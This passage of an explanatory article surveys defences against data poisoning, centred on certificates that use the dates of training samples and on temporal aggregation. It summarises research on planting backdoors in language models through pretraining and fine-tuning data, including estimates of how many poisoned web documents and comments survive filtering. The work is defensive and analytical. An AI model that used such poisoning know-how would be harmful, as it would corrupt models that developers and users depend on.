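# Using the dates of training data to defend against data poisoning

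## What is data poisoning, and why is counting poisoned samples not enough?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants, alters or removes some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Most defences with mathematical guarantees assume a limit on how many pieces of data the attacker controls. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit based on time instead. Much training data carries a date, and an attacker who starts in June has no obvious way to add to data that a collector stored in May. The older data, and models trained only on it, would then be unaffected, however much poisoned data the attacker produces.

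A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called samples, which together make up its training data. For an image classifier, a sample is a picture with a label such as "truck"; for a spam filter, it is a message that someone has marked as spam or not spam. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, which is called fine-tuning or, more broadly, post-training. The pretraining collection is too large for anyone to read in full, and strangers wrote nearly all of it.

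### What attackers aim for

The least targeted poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse overall. Flipping enough labels in a spam filter's training data, for example, makes the filter worse at everything, but the developer will probably notice because the filter does badly on ordinary tests. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the filter to let one particular message through and doesn't try to change how it handles the rest. A backdoor depends on a trigger, which is a word, phrase or visual pattern chosen by the attacker. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker taught it to do. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in neural networks to a 2017 demonstration in which digital stickers on pictures of stop signs made an image classifier misidentify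 the signs.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists these as availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. The most important difference for a defender is how visible they are. Label flipping lowers performance overall, while a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also draws this contrast. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about backdoors from a good test score.

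Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Dates on training samples cannot defend against model poisoning. Fendley and colleagues also found that nearly all published attacks on language models insert or replace text, and that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion, although the usual mathematical description of data poisoning allows for it.

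### Counting the changes

That description starts from two training sets. Let $D$ be the set that the developer would have collected with no attacker around, and $D'$ the set that the developer actually collects. The distance between them is the number of samples that appear in one but not the other:

$$|D \ominus D'| = |(D \setminus D') \cup (D' \setminus D)|$$

The distance $|D \ominus D'|$ is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns $D$ into $D'$. Altering a sample counts twice, once for removing the original and once for inserting the new version. The attacker has a budget $\tau$ and may choose any $D'$ with $|D \ominus D'| \le \tau$, with no restriction on what the poisoned samples contain. A model trained on $D'$ gives the answer $f(D', x_0)$ to an input $x_0$, whose correct answer is $y_0$. The attack succeeds if some $D'$ within the budget makes $f(D', x_0) \ne y_0$.

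A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. It is stronger than a good result against known attacks because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to get one by partitioning the data and voting. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for computing a number from a sample's content, assigns every sample to one of $k$ groups. The number depends on that sample alone, so adding or deleting other samples never moves it to a different group. The developer trains $k$ separate models, one per group, and the label with the most votes wins. One inserted or removed sample changes one group, therefore one model, therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a picture: 34 for "truck", 13 for "car" and 3 for other labels. Each vote that the attacker turns from "truck" to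 "car" cuts the lead of 21 by two, so after ten changes "truck" still wins by 24 to 23, and the prediction has a certificate for ten changes. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the winner $c$ and $n_{c'}$ for a rival $c'$, the certified number is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ adds one vote to rivals that would win a tie. The guarantee extends to backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model whose training data contains no poison.

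How much poison this defence tolerates depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models and certified half of the test images against 509 changes to the training data, or 0.85% of it. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs, they certified half against only nine changes, or under 0.02%. Adding models did not help on CIFAR-10. Going from 50 models to 250 makes each vote matter less, but it also cuts each model's training data from 1,000 pictures to about 200. Accuracy fell from 70% to 56%, and the median certificate fell from nine changes to five.

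There may be a limit to how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to get an input right, then any defence working from $N$ samples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If about one sample in $n$ is poisoned, a batch just large enough to learn from will contain about one poisoned sample on average. They proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, but not in general. It fits the results above, since digits take fewer examples to learn than photographs do. Wang and Feizi put the typical tolerance of existing defences at 0.1% of the data or less; MNIST, which is easy to learn, is an exception.

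### Why the budget is hard to defend

A certificate for nine changes is useful only if there is reason to think the attacker will make no more than nine. Wang and Feizi point to common situations where there is no such reason. When a developer scrapes the web, an attacker can always post another page, and when users contribute the data, one person can pose as many users. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that getting a fake account through the text-message check used by online platforms cost an average of 26 US cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and nearly five dollars in Japan over the year to July 2025. At the American price, verifying 250 accounts would cost 65 dollars.

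Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), that share is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This assumption made larger models seem safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

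Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that view and found it wrong. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, where a rise of 50 already means visible damage. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every size,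 while 100 documents did not work. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in an existing 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

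However, 250 documents may not be enough for every attack. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. With a different backdoor, one that switches the model's language, they found that further clean training gradually weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder goal through both pretraining and post-training, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action on the user's computer. In a model of 4 billion parameters, 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the text) left a backdoor that still worked on 1.4% of test prompts after clean post-training, counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run. With 200 times as much poison, the rate was 20%. An attacker with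 an ambitious goal may therefore need many thousands of documents for a dependable result, which is still very little compared with the size of the web.

Partition-and-vote defences struggle to withstand even 250 poisoned documents. Since $k$ models can certify at most $k/2$ changes, this takes at least 500 models, all voting the same way. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each 520 million. By the 20-to-one rule, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, did train 500 models, but by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model on 100 examples each. For the median test case, they certified that an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, about 0.5%, to make the model call a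 different software tool. This is well above the usual tolerance, but answering took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the unmodified model. The certificate also does not cover poison in the pretraining data, which all 500 models share.

### Getting poison into the training set

Posting text online is not the same as getting it into a model. Crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, miss some of it, and developers throw away most of what crawlers bring back. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated these losses for text in public comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting past each stage. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much pretraining text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped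 their own text for existing comments in stored copies of pages. The software that reduces a web page to plain text kept 71.9% of the insertions, and filters for language and quality let 5.5% of those through:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, or roughly one in 750. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to end up with 250 surviving documents. But the attacker can skip pages without comments, which removes the first factor and reduces the number needed to about 6,300 comments (250 divided by $0.719 \times 0.055$).

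These figures are rough and could be too low for several reasons. The 3.4% includes every page where comments appear, even if a stranger can't post there. In the survey of comment platforms by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form that works without an account. For an attacker with no accounts, that would raise the random-page figure to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on live sites, and they used one open set of filters, while the large AI companies may filter differently. Combining their survival rate with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues also mixes two kinds of poison, because the test comments were fluent and averaged under 40 words, while the backdoor documents were much longer and contained gibberish. This difference could matter because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on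 it. In a simulation of that step, only 1.2% of gibberish insertions survived, compared with 65% of plain false claims.

The defender still has no basis for choosing a value for $\tau$. Filters make it harder to get each document through, but the attacker can respond by posting more. To justify a budget, the defender would have to predict how much effort an unknown person will put in. If that prediction is too low by a factor of ten, which may take the attacker little extra work, the guarantee no longer holds at all.

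Time is scarcer for an attacker than samples are. Opening ten thousand accounts today does not put anything in last year's archive, although a new comment can appear under an old article. A defense might therefore be able to rely on a limit on time instead of on the number of poisoned samples.

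## How can the date of a sample limit an attacker?

In the usual description of data poisoning, a training sample is an input $x$ paired with its label $y$. Wang and Feizi add a third entry, the birth date $t$, which records when the sample became available for collection. For a spam filter, a sample consists of a message, the label "spam" or "not spam", and a date such as March. Time is measured in whole periods (months, in the examples below), and the developer trains a new model after each one.

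The attacker may insert any number of samples $(x, y, t)$, with any content and any labels, and may remove any number of clean ones. The one thing the attacker can't do is set $t$ directly. If the attack runs from period $s$ to period $e$, every sample that the attacker inserts or removes has a date in that range:

$$s \le t \le e$$

So no poisoned sample is dated before the attack started, and the assumption also rules out dates after the attack ended. If an attack runs from March to May, the samples from June onwards must be exactly the ones that would have arrived without the attacker. This second part of the assumption is more likely to fail, because poison can have effects that continue without the attacker.

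Attackers keep some influence over dates. They can spread their samples over three months or post them all just before a collection they know about. They can also block a clean upload in March and insert the same content in April, which removes $(x, y, \text{March})$ from the data and adds $(x, y, \text{April})$. The threat model allows this because both changes fall within the attack. Under the same model, the attacker cannot move the content back to January or make a February sample vanish before the collector has saved it.

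### Earliness and duration

As before, $D$ is the clean dataset, $D'$ is the one actually collected, and $D \ominus D'$ contains the samples that appear in only one of them. Let $T$ be the last period of data collection. Wang and Feizi measure an attack by two numbers:

$$\text{earliness} = T - \min_{(x,y,t) \in D \ominus D'} t + 1$$

$$\text{duration} = \max_{(x,y,t) \in D \ominus D'} t \; - \min_{(x,y,t) \in D \ominus D'} t + 1$$

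Earliness is how long before the end of collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If an attack runs from March (month 3) to May (month 5) and collection ends in August (month 8), its earliness is $8 - 3 + 1 = 6$ months and its duration is $5 - 3 + 1 = 3$ months. The added 1 makes each count include both its first and last months. Neither measure depends on how many samples the attacker poisons during the attack.

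If the developer keeps collecting until December, the same attack has an earliness of ten months, but its duration is still three months. An attack must therefore have begun recently to fall within a limit on earliness, but a short attack can fall within a limit on duration however long ago it happened.

A prediction for an input $x_0$ is robust against duration $w$ if

$$f(D', x_0) = f(D, x_0) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with duration at most } w$$

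and robustness against earliness has the same definition with "earliness" in place of "duration". Robustness against duration is the harder of the two to achieve. An attack can't last longer than the time since it began, so a prediction that withstands every three-month attack also withstands every attack that began in the last three months. The reverse does not hold, since an attack from January to March has a duration of three months but, by August, an earliness of eight.

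The developer has only $D'$, not the clean data $D$, but the guarantee still covers $D$ because $D \ominus D'$ is the same set whichever dataset comes first. If no three-month attack on $D'$ could change the prediction, then undoing a three-month attack could not change it either, so training on $D$ would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

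The simplest way to get a guarantee against unlimited samples is to throw away recent data. Suppose collection ends in August and the developer trains only on samples dated February or earlier. In any attack with an earliness of six months or less, every changed sample is dated March or later. $D$ and $D'$ are then identical through February, so they give the same model, provided that any randomness in training is fixed in advance. The number of samples the attacker changes doesn't matter, because none of them reaches the training set. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from data dated after February.

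Discarding data doesn't work when only the attack's duration is limited, because the developer does not know which three months to discard. Wang and Feizi's own defence instead trains models on data from different periods and combines their predictions by vote, so a short attack reaches only some of the models.

### Limiting time and numbers together

A developer could combine a time limit with a limit on the number of poisoned samples by assuming that the attack lasts at most $w$ periods and involves at most $\tau$ samples. Fewer attacks satisfy both conditions, so more predictions will qualify for a certificate. But the developer then has to justify $\tau$, which was the original difficulty.

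A more useful combination allows unlimited poison in recent data and a small amount in older data:

$$\left|\{(x,y,t) \in D \ominus D' : t \le T - w\}\right| \le \tau$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary budget on poisoned samples, and with $\tau = 0$ it is a limit of $w$ on earliness. When both are positive, it covers an attacker who gets a few samples into the archive despite the dates. A simple defence discards the last $w$ periods of data and applies Levine and Feizi's partition-and-vote method to the rest. In the earlier example with 50 models, the prediction "truck" had a certificate for ten changes. If all 50 models had trained only on data more than six months old, that prediction would withstand ten changes to the old data plus any number of changes to data from the last six months.

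Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also limit both time and size, but for continual learning, where a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and can't go back to the old ones. They limit how many tasks the attacker poisons and how much the attacker changes the data in each. They prove that if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed while the sequence grows, the model can recover from changes of any size, meaning that its error approaches the best achievable. If the attacker keeps poisoning a constant fraction of the tasks, recovery is no longer certain. When the changes are unlimited in size, or consistently push the data in one direction, in some cases no defence of the kind they study can guarantee recovery.

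Hu and Duan's defence against rare attacks rejects suspicious updates. A large jump in the model could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task repairing earlier damage, so they compare the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them.

Their method of counting poisoned tasks favors the defender more than measuring duration does when the attacks are spread out. With one task per month, an attacker who strikes only in January and December poisons two tasks, but the attack lasts twelve months. However, the result concerns a model's average performance in the long run and does not certify individual predictions.

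### Does the attacker have to plan everything in advance?

Hu and Duan's attacker sees the current model before choosing what to change. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) object that Wang and Feizi's attacker, as they read it, spreads the poison over time but plants it "in one shot", without reacting to what the model learns. If a developer retrains every month, a real attacker has a chance to react every month. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack on recommender systems that uses reinforcement learning to refine the poison according to how the system responds. Bose and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers did more damage than attackers who fixed their plan beforehand.

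The guarantee mostly still holds against an attacker who adapts to the released models. Suppose an attacker posts some pages in March, tries the model released in April, notices that one phrase had no effect, and posts something different in April and again in May. The result is a dataset $D'$ with a duration of three months. A certificate of robustness against a duration of three months covers every such dataset, including this one. Watching the model helps the attacker find a damaging $D'$, but the certificate already covers the most damaging one. Likewise, a certificate for ten changed samples holds against someone who studies the model for a year before picking the ten.

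Adaptation does help against predictions that have no certificate. An attacker can probe for these and spend all the poison on them.

The argument also holds only if the model depends on nothing but the dataset that the certificate describes. This is true if the developer retrains from stored samples, but not if the developer keeps updating last month's model and deletes the old data. In that case, poison from March can still affect the model in August, even though the dataset no longer contains any samples from March. Such a developer has to count everything the model has ever trained on as part of the dataset.

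The guarantee also requires the clean dataset $D$ to be the same whatever the attacker does. An attacker who acts over several months can violate this condition and so break the guarantee.

### When a poisoned model changes the honest data

Suppose the model poisoned in March is released in April, and honest people use it to help write their posts through August. Some of those posts differ from what their authors would have written with a clean model, so they belong to $D \ominus D'$ even though the attacker never modified them. The attacker stopped in May, but the changed samples run from March to August. The duration is therefore six months instead of three, and a certificate for three months no longer applies.

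The earliness is still six months, because the oldest changed sample still dates from March. Feedback can affect only later samples, so it can break a guarantee about duration but not one about earliness.

Feedback through the model also requires the attack to have changed something that users see. If certificates cover all the answers that people get from the April model, those answers are the same as a clean model's, and people have no reason to write anything different. The influence gets through only where the attacker has succeeded in changing an answer. (People can also quote or reply to a poisoned post directly, with no model involved.)

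There is decent evidence that a slanted model affects what its users write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant secretly set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote alone, though they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone.

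Filtering out text that a model wrote may not solve this, because the model's ideas can also end up in sentences that people type themselves. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 1,291 writing sessions, people who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to cover that topic in their essay, even after accounting for the text they had accepted from the assistant.

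The same can happen with labels. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and then saw the answer of an AI system biased towards "sad". Exactly half of the groups were sadder. Before using the AI, participants chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "sad" in 56.3% of the judgements they made before seeing its answer for that group, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. If people like these were labelling training data, their later labels would carry the bias even when they didn't look at the model's output.

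None of these experiments used a model that an attacker had poisoned, and none trained a new model on what the participants produced. The assistants in the experiments were also constantly biased, while honest users would pick up almost nothing from a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger.

Results on synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates, are similar. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models with existing attacks and then asked them ordinary questions. Less than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison, because ordinary questions rarely concern the attacker's subject. In the collections of questions they examined, at most 0.24% did. But they also designed an attack that hides its message inside ordinary training samples, at points where the model is likely to repeat it in unrelated answers. Models trained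 on those answers were about as badly affected as the original model. For image generators, *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on a poisoned model's pictures also drew the logo that the attacker had planted. An attacker can therefore design poison whose effect continues after the attack ends.

How far such a loop could go depends on how much fresh human data arrives. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a model that retrains in rounds. Each round adds $m$ samples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model. If training adds at most $\delta$ to whatever bias the data already has, the total added bias never exceeds

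$$\frac{m + k}{m}\,\delta$$

With equal numbers of human and model labels, this is $2\delta$, however many rounds pass. With nine model labels for every human one, it is $10\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto start with clean human data and have no attacker, so this bias comes from training itself. A planted bias might stay bounded in a similar way if enough untouched human data keeps arriving. A certificate for duration would still fail, because duration depends on which samples changed and not on how much, so even a slight influence that never dies out counts as an attack with no end.

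A narrower guarantee still holds if the developer compares the collected data with the same data minus the attacker's insertions, keeping the honest posts as people actually wrote them. If the attacker was active for only three months, a certificate for three months shows that the insertions did not directly change the prediction. It cannot show that the honest posts are free of the attacker's influence.

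### A guarantee against an attacker who never stops

Bose and colleagues certify a learner that adjusts the model's parameters $\theta_t$ each time a new data point $z_t$ arrives, rather than retraining on a stored dataset. With probability $\varepsilon$, the point comes from an attacker who knows the model's entire history and may choose any point from an allowed set, such as all points below a certain size. Otherwise, it comes from honest users. The attack goes on forever, so limits on earliness and duration would be useless.

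The certificate is an upper limit on the model's average loss in the long run, where loss is a measure of how badly the model does. To find it, Bose and colleagues choose a function $\lambda$ that gives every possible state of the model a number. Roughly, this number stands for how much future damage that state makes possible. They then look for the worst case of a single step, over all model states $\theta$ and all points the attacker might choose:

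$$c = \sup_{\theta,\; z^{\text{adv}}} \Big( \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the current loss and $\theta'$ is the state after the update. In every step, the loss is at most $c$ plus the expected drop in $\lambda$. Summing these inequalities over many steps cancels the intermediate values of $\lambda$, leaving only the first and last. Dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, as long as $\lambda$ does not grow without limit. The average loss is therefore at most $c$, whatever the attacker's strategy. Any choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, but some choices give a lower limit than others.

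Finding a good $\lambda$ is hard in general. Bose and colleagues find one for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. They tested classifiers that separate two kinds of image, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with 1% to 5% of the data coming from the attacker. The losses stayed below the certified limit under all three kinds of attack they tried. They also applied the method to a simple model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. Such models are a natural target for poisoning because they often learn from ratings supplied by ordinary users. They leave deep neural networks to future work.

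Unlike Wang and Feizi's guarantee, this one handles continuous updating and endless attacks. But it limits average loss and does not protect individual predictions. It also depends on $\varepsilon$, which an attacker can raise by opening more accounts, so the developer must again estimate how much data a stranger can supply. The guarantee does not solve the feedback problem either, because Bose and colleagues draw the honest data from a distribution that stays the same however badly the model behaves.

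## How does voting among models from different periods give a guarantee?

Wang and Feizi call their defence temporal aggregation. At the end of each period, the developer trains one new model, called a base classifier, on the data from the last $n$ periods, where $n$ is the base coverage. The older base classifiers are not retrained. For each input, each of the latest $k$ base classifiers predicts a label, and the defence outputs the most common one. The number $k$ is the aggregation size.

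With $n = 2$ and $k = 5$, for example, the classifiers from April, May, June, July and August vote at the end of August. Each was trained on data from its own month and the month before, so the April classifier used March and April data. At the end of September, the developer trains a classifier on August and September data, and it replaces the April classifier in the vote. The first vote among all $k$ classifiers requires $k + n - 1$ periods of data, which is six months here.

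Let $f_j$ be the classifier trained at the end of period $j$, and let $T$ be the latest period. The prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=T-k+1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[f_j(x) = y]$$

where the indicator is 1 if $f_j$ chooses the label $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. As in Levine and Feizi's method, which splits the data by content instead of by date, a fixed order of the labels settles ties.

Researchers had already used votes like this to keep up with data that changes over time. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods. Street and Kim's Streaming Ensemble Algorithm replaces the weakest classifier, not the oldest. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble weights each classifier's vote according to its errors on the newest data. Both rules make sense for accuracy, but they let a recent attacker interfere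 with old classifiers. Under the weighted rule, poison in the newest month could change the weight of every vote, even those of classifiers trained long before the attack. Temporal aggregation retires classifiers by age alone and counts all votes equally, so poison can change a classifier's vote only by getting into its training data.

### If the attack began recently

Suppose the attack has an earliness of at most $w$, so that all the poison is in the last $w$ periods. A classifier trained before then has seen only older data, which leaves at most $w$ classifiers for the attacker to influence. In the worst case, all of them vote for the same wrong label. The prediction $y$ is safe if, for every rival label $y'$,

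$$\sum_{j=T-k+1}^{T-w} \mathbb{1}[f_j(x) = y] \;\ge\; \sum_{j=T-k+1}^{T-w} \mathbb{1}[f_j(x) = y'] + \min(w, k) + \mathbb{1}[y' < y]$$

The left side counts the votes for $y$ from the old classifiers, which the attacker can't reach. The right side counts the rival's votes from those same classifiers, adds every vote the attacker can reach, and adds one more if the rival would win a tie. This is Wang and Feizi's theorem for bounded earliness. The developer needs only the votes to check this condition, so they can compute a separate certificate for each prediction as it is made.

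Suppose 24 monthly classifiers, each trained on a single month of data ($k = 24$, $n = 1$), vote on whether a message is spam, with ties going to "spam". The four newest vote "not spam" and the other twenty vote "spam". The certificate then reaches an earliness of twelve months, because even if an attacker controls the twelve newest classifiers, the twelve oldest still vote "spam" and the tie goes to "spam". With thirteen months, the attacker could change the result to "not spam" by 13 votes to 11.

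If the four dissenters are the oldest classifiers, the same 20 to 4 vote certifies only eight months. The eight newest classifiers all vote "spam", so flipping them ties the vote at 12 to 12, and a ninth month would give the attacker a majority. Dissent among the newest classifiers shortens the certified period less than dissent among the oldest, because the attacker gains nothing from controlling a classifier that already votes for the rival label.

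With more than two labels, the runner-up is not always the most dangerous rival. Suppose that, of 24 classifiers, 17 vote for "politics", the four newest for "travel" and the three oldest for "sport". "Travel" has more votes than "sport", but its votes come from classifiers the attacker could poison anyway. If ties go to "politics", the prediction would withstand ten months of poison in favour of "travel" but only nine in favour of "sport". The condition must therefore hold for every rival, and the certificate is nine months.

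### If the attack was short but may be old

An attack with a duration of $w$ periods can fall anywhere in the past, and wider base coverage makes it more damaging. With $n = 3$, the data from March goes into the classifiers of March, April and May. An attack from March to May therefore reaches five classifiers, from March to July. In general, an attack that starts in period $s$ and lasts $w$ periods reaches $f_s$ and the classifiers after it, up to $w + n - 1$ in all. Call this run of classifiers $R_s$. Wang and Feizi's theorem for bounded duration requires, for every rival $y'$ and every possible first affected classifier $f_s$ among the voters,

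$$\sum_{j \notin R_s} \mathbb{1}[f_j(x) = y] \;\ge\; \sum_{j \notin R_s} \mathbb{1}[f_j(x) = y'] + \min(w + n - 1, k) + \mathbb{1}[y' < y]$$

where $j$ runs over the voting classifiers outside $R_s$. The reasoning is the same as for earliness, except that the developer doesn't know where the affected run is and has to check every position.

The base coverage $n$ does not appear in the condition for earliness. The extra $n - 1$ classifiers in the condition for duration are those trained after the attack ended, while poisoned months were still among the last $n$. The condition for earliness allows for an attack that continued up to the present, in which case no such classifiers exist yet. Increasing $n$ only gives the classifiers trained before the attack more old data, all of which is clean.

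In the 20 to 4 vote with $n = 1$, the duration certificate is eight months whether the four classifiers that vote "not spam" are the oldest or the newest, because an attacker who can choose the dates can pick a run of classifiers that all vote "spam". If every sixth classifier votes "not spam", any run of nine includes at least one of them, and the certificate rises to nine months. If the four are the oldest or the newest and each classifier trains on three months of data, the certificate falls to six months, because a six-month attack then affects eight classifiers.

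Even a unanimous vote has a limit. If all $k$ classifiers agree and ties go to the winner, an attack that reaches $q$ of them leaves $k - q$ votes against $q$, so $q$ can be at most $k/2$. Setting $q = w$ for earliness and $q = w + n - 1$ for duration gives

$$w_{\text{earliness}} \le \frac{k}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{duration}} \le \frac{k}{2} - n + 1$$

rounded down to whole periods. With 24 monthly classifiers, the best possible earliness certificate is twelve months whatever $n$ is. The best duration certificate is twelve months for $n = 1$ and ten for $n = 3$. Once $n$ exceeds $k/2$, there is no duration certificate at all.

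A longer guarantee therefore needs more voters, and the added voters are older. To certify against a year of poisoning, the developer must include a classifier whose newest training data is almost two years old. With $k = 24$ and $n = 3$, data from a poisoned month also influences votes for 26 months, until the last classifier trained on it leaves the vote.

Shorter periods don't avoid this, since certifying against a year of poisoning with weekly classifiers takes 104 classifiers, which again cover two years. Shorter periods do allow the length of a short attack to be counted more precisely. A ten-day attack that begins on 25 March touches two calendar months, so it counts as a two-month attack on a monthly schedule but as two or three weeks on a weekly one. However, each weekly classifier would have only about a quarter as much data to learn from.

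### If the data is already poisoned

A certificate applies whether the training data is clean or poisoned. With a duration certificate of eight months, if the data is clean, an attack would have had to last at least nine months to change the prediction. If the data is poisoned, the attack must have lasted at least nine months to have produced the prediction.

The developer cannot tell from the certificate which case applies. An attacker who has poisoned twenty months in a row might get twenty classifiers to vote "not spam" on a spam message. The vote would be 20 to 4 for the wrong label, and it would have a duration certificate of eight months, the same as a 20 to 4 vote without any poisoning. The certificate would still be valid, because no attack of eight months or less could have caused the error.

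*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that always answers "negative" as an extreme example of stability without correctness. Poisoning can't change its answers, even when they are wrong. In temporal aggregation, 24 classifiers that always answered "not spam" would give every message a unanimous vote and the largest possible certificate. A useful test of the defence therefore has to count only predictions that are both certified and correct.

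Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, which certifies that a label is correct. Their learner starts with a set of possible rules for assigning labels and assumes that the true rule is one of them. It then keeps every rule that disagrees with no more of the training data than the attacker could have changed. If those rules all give a new input the same label, that label must be correct.

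The assumption about the true rule is hard to make useful for neural networks. Blum and Saless (2024) explain in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that the learner has to abstain on an input if two rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about that input. Very flexible models can fit the same data in many ways, so the learner would abstain on nearly every input. Blum and Saless rank the rules by complexity and guarantee the label only if the true rule is simpler than a stated level. This lets the learner give useful guarantees with flexible models, but the developer must decide how complex the true rule might be. The general version also has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input, although they found faster algorithms for some special cases.

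Both papers assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples, but the same argument would work with a limit on earliness. If the attack began within the last six months, all the data from before then is clean, so every rule that contradicts it can be ruled out. A label would be certified wherever the remaining rules agree, provided that the correct answers haven't changed since. That assumption may be harder to defend than the limit on the attack for something like spam, where senders keep changing their methods.

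### Attacks in separate bursts

An attack with gaps can have a long duration and still reach few classifiers. If an attacker poisons the data in January and again the following January, the duration is 13 months, and even a unanimous vote of 24 classifiers can certify a duration of at most 12 months. But if each classifier trains on one month of data, the poison reaches only two of the 24, and the other 22 could outvote them.

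Counting poisoned periods, as Hu and Duan do, avoids this problem. Wang and Feizi's theorems do not do so, but the same vote also yields a guarantee of that kind for individual predictions. The data from one period trains at most $n$ classifiers, so poison in $m$ periods reaches at most $mn$ of them, wherever those periods fall. As in Levine and Feizi's method, each captured vote can cut the winner's lead by two. If $v_y$ classifiers vote for the winner and $v_{y'}$ for a rival, the prediction cannot change as long as, for every rival,

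$$2mn \le v_y - v_{y'} - \mathbb{1}[y' < y]$$

In the 20 to 4 vote with $n = 1$, the lead is 16 and the prediction withstands any eight poisoned months, in any pattern. The duration certificate also covers eight months when the dissenting classifiers are all at one end, so in that case the guarantee can include scattered attacks without covering fewer months. With $n = 3$, the same vote withstands only two scattered months, because three could change nine votes, enough to reverse the result.

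Counting $n$ classifiers for every poisoned period is too pessimistic when some of the periods are adjacent. A burst of $\ell$ periods reaches at most $\ell + n - 1$ classifiers, so $m$ poisoned periods in $r$ separate bursts reach at most

$$m + r(n - 1)$$

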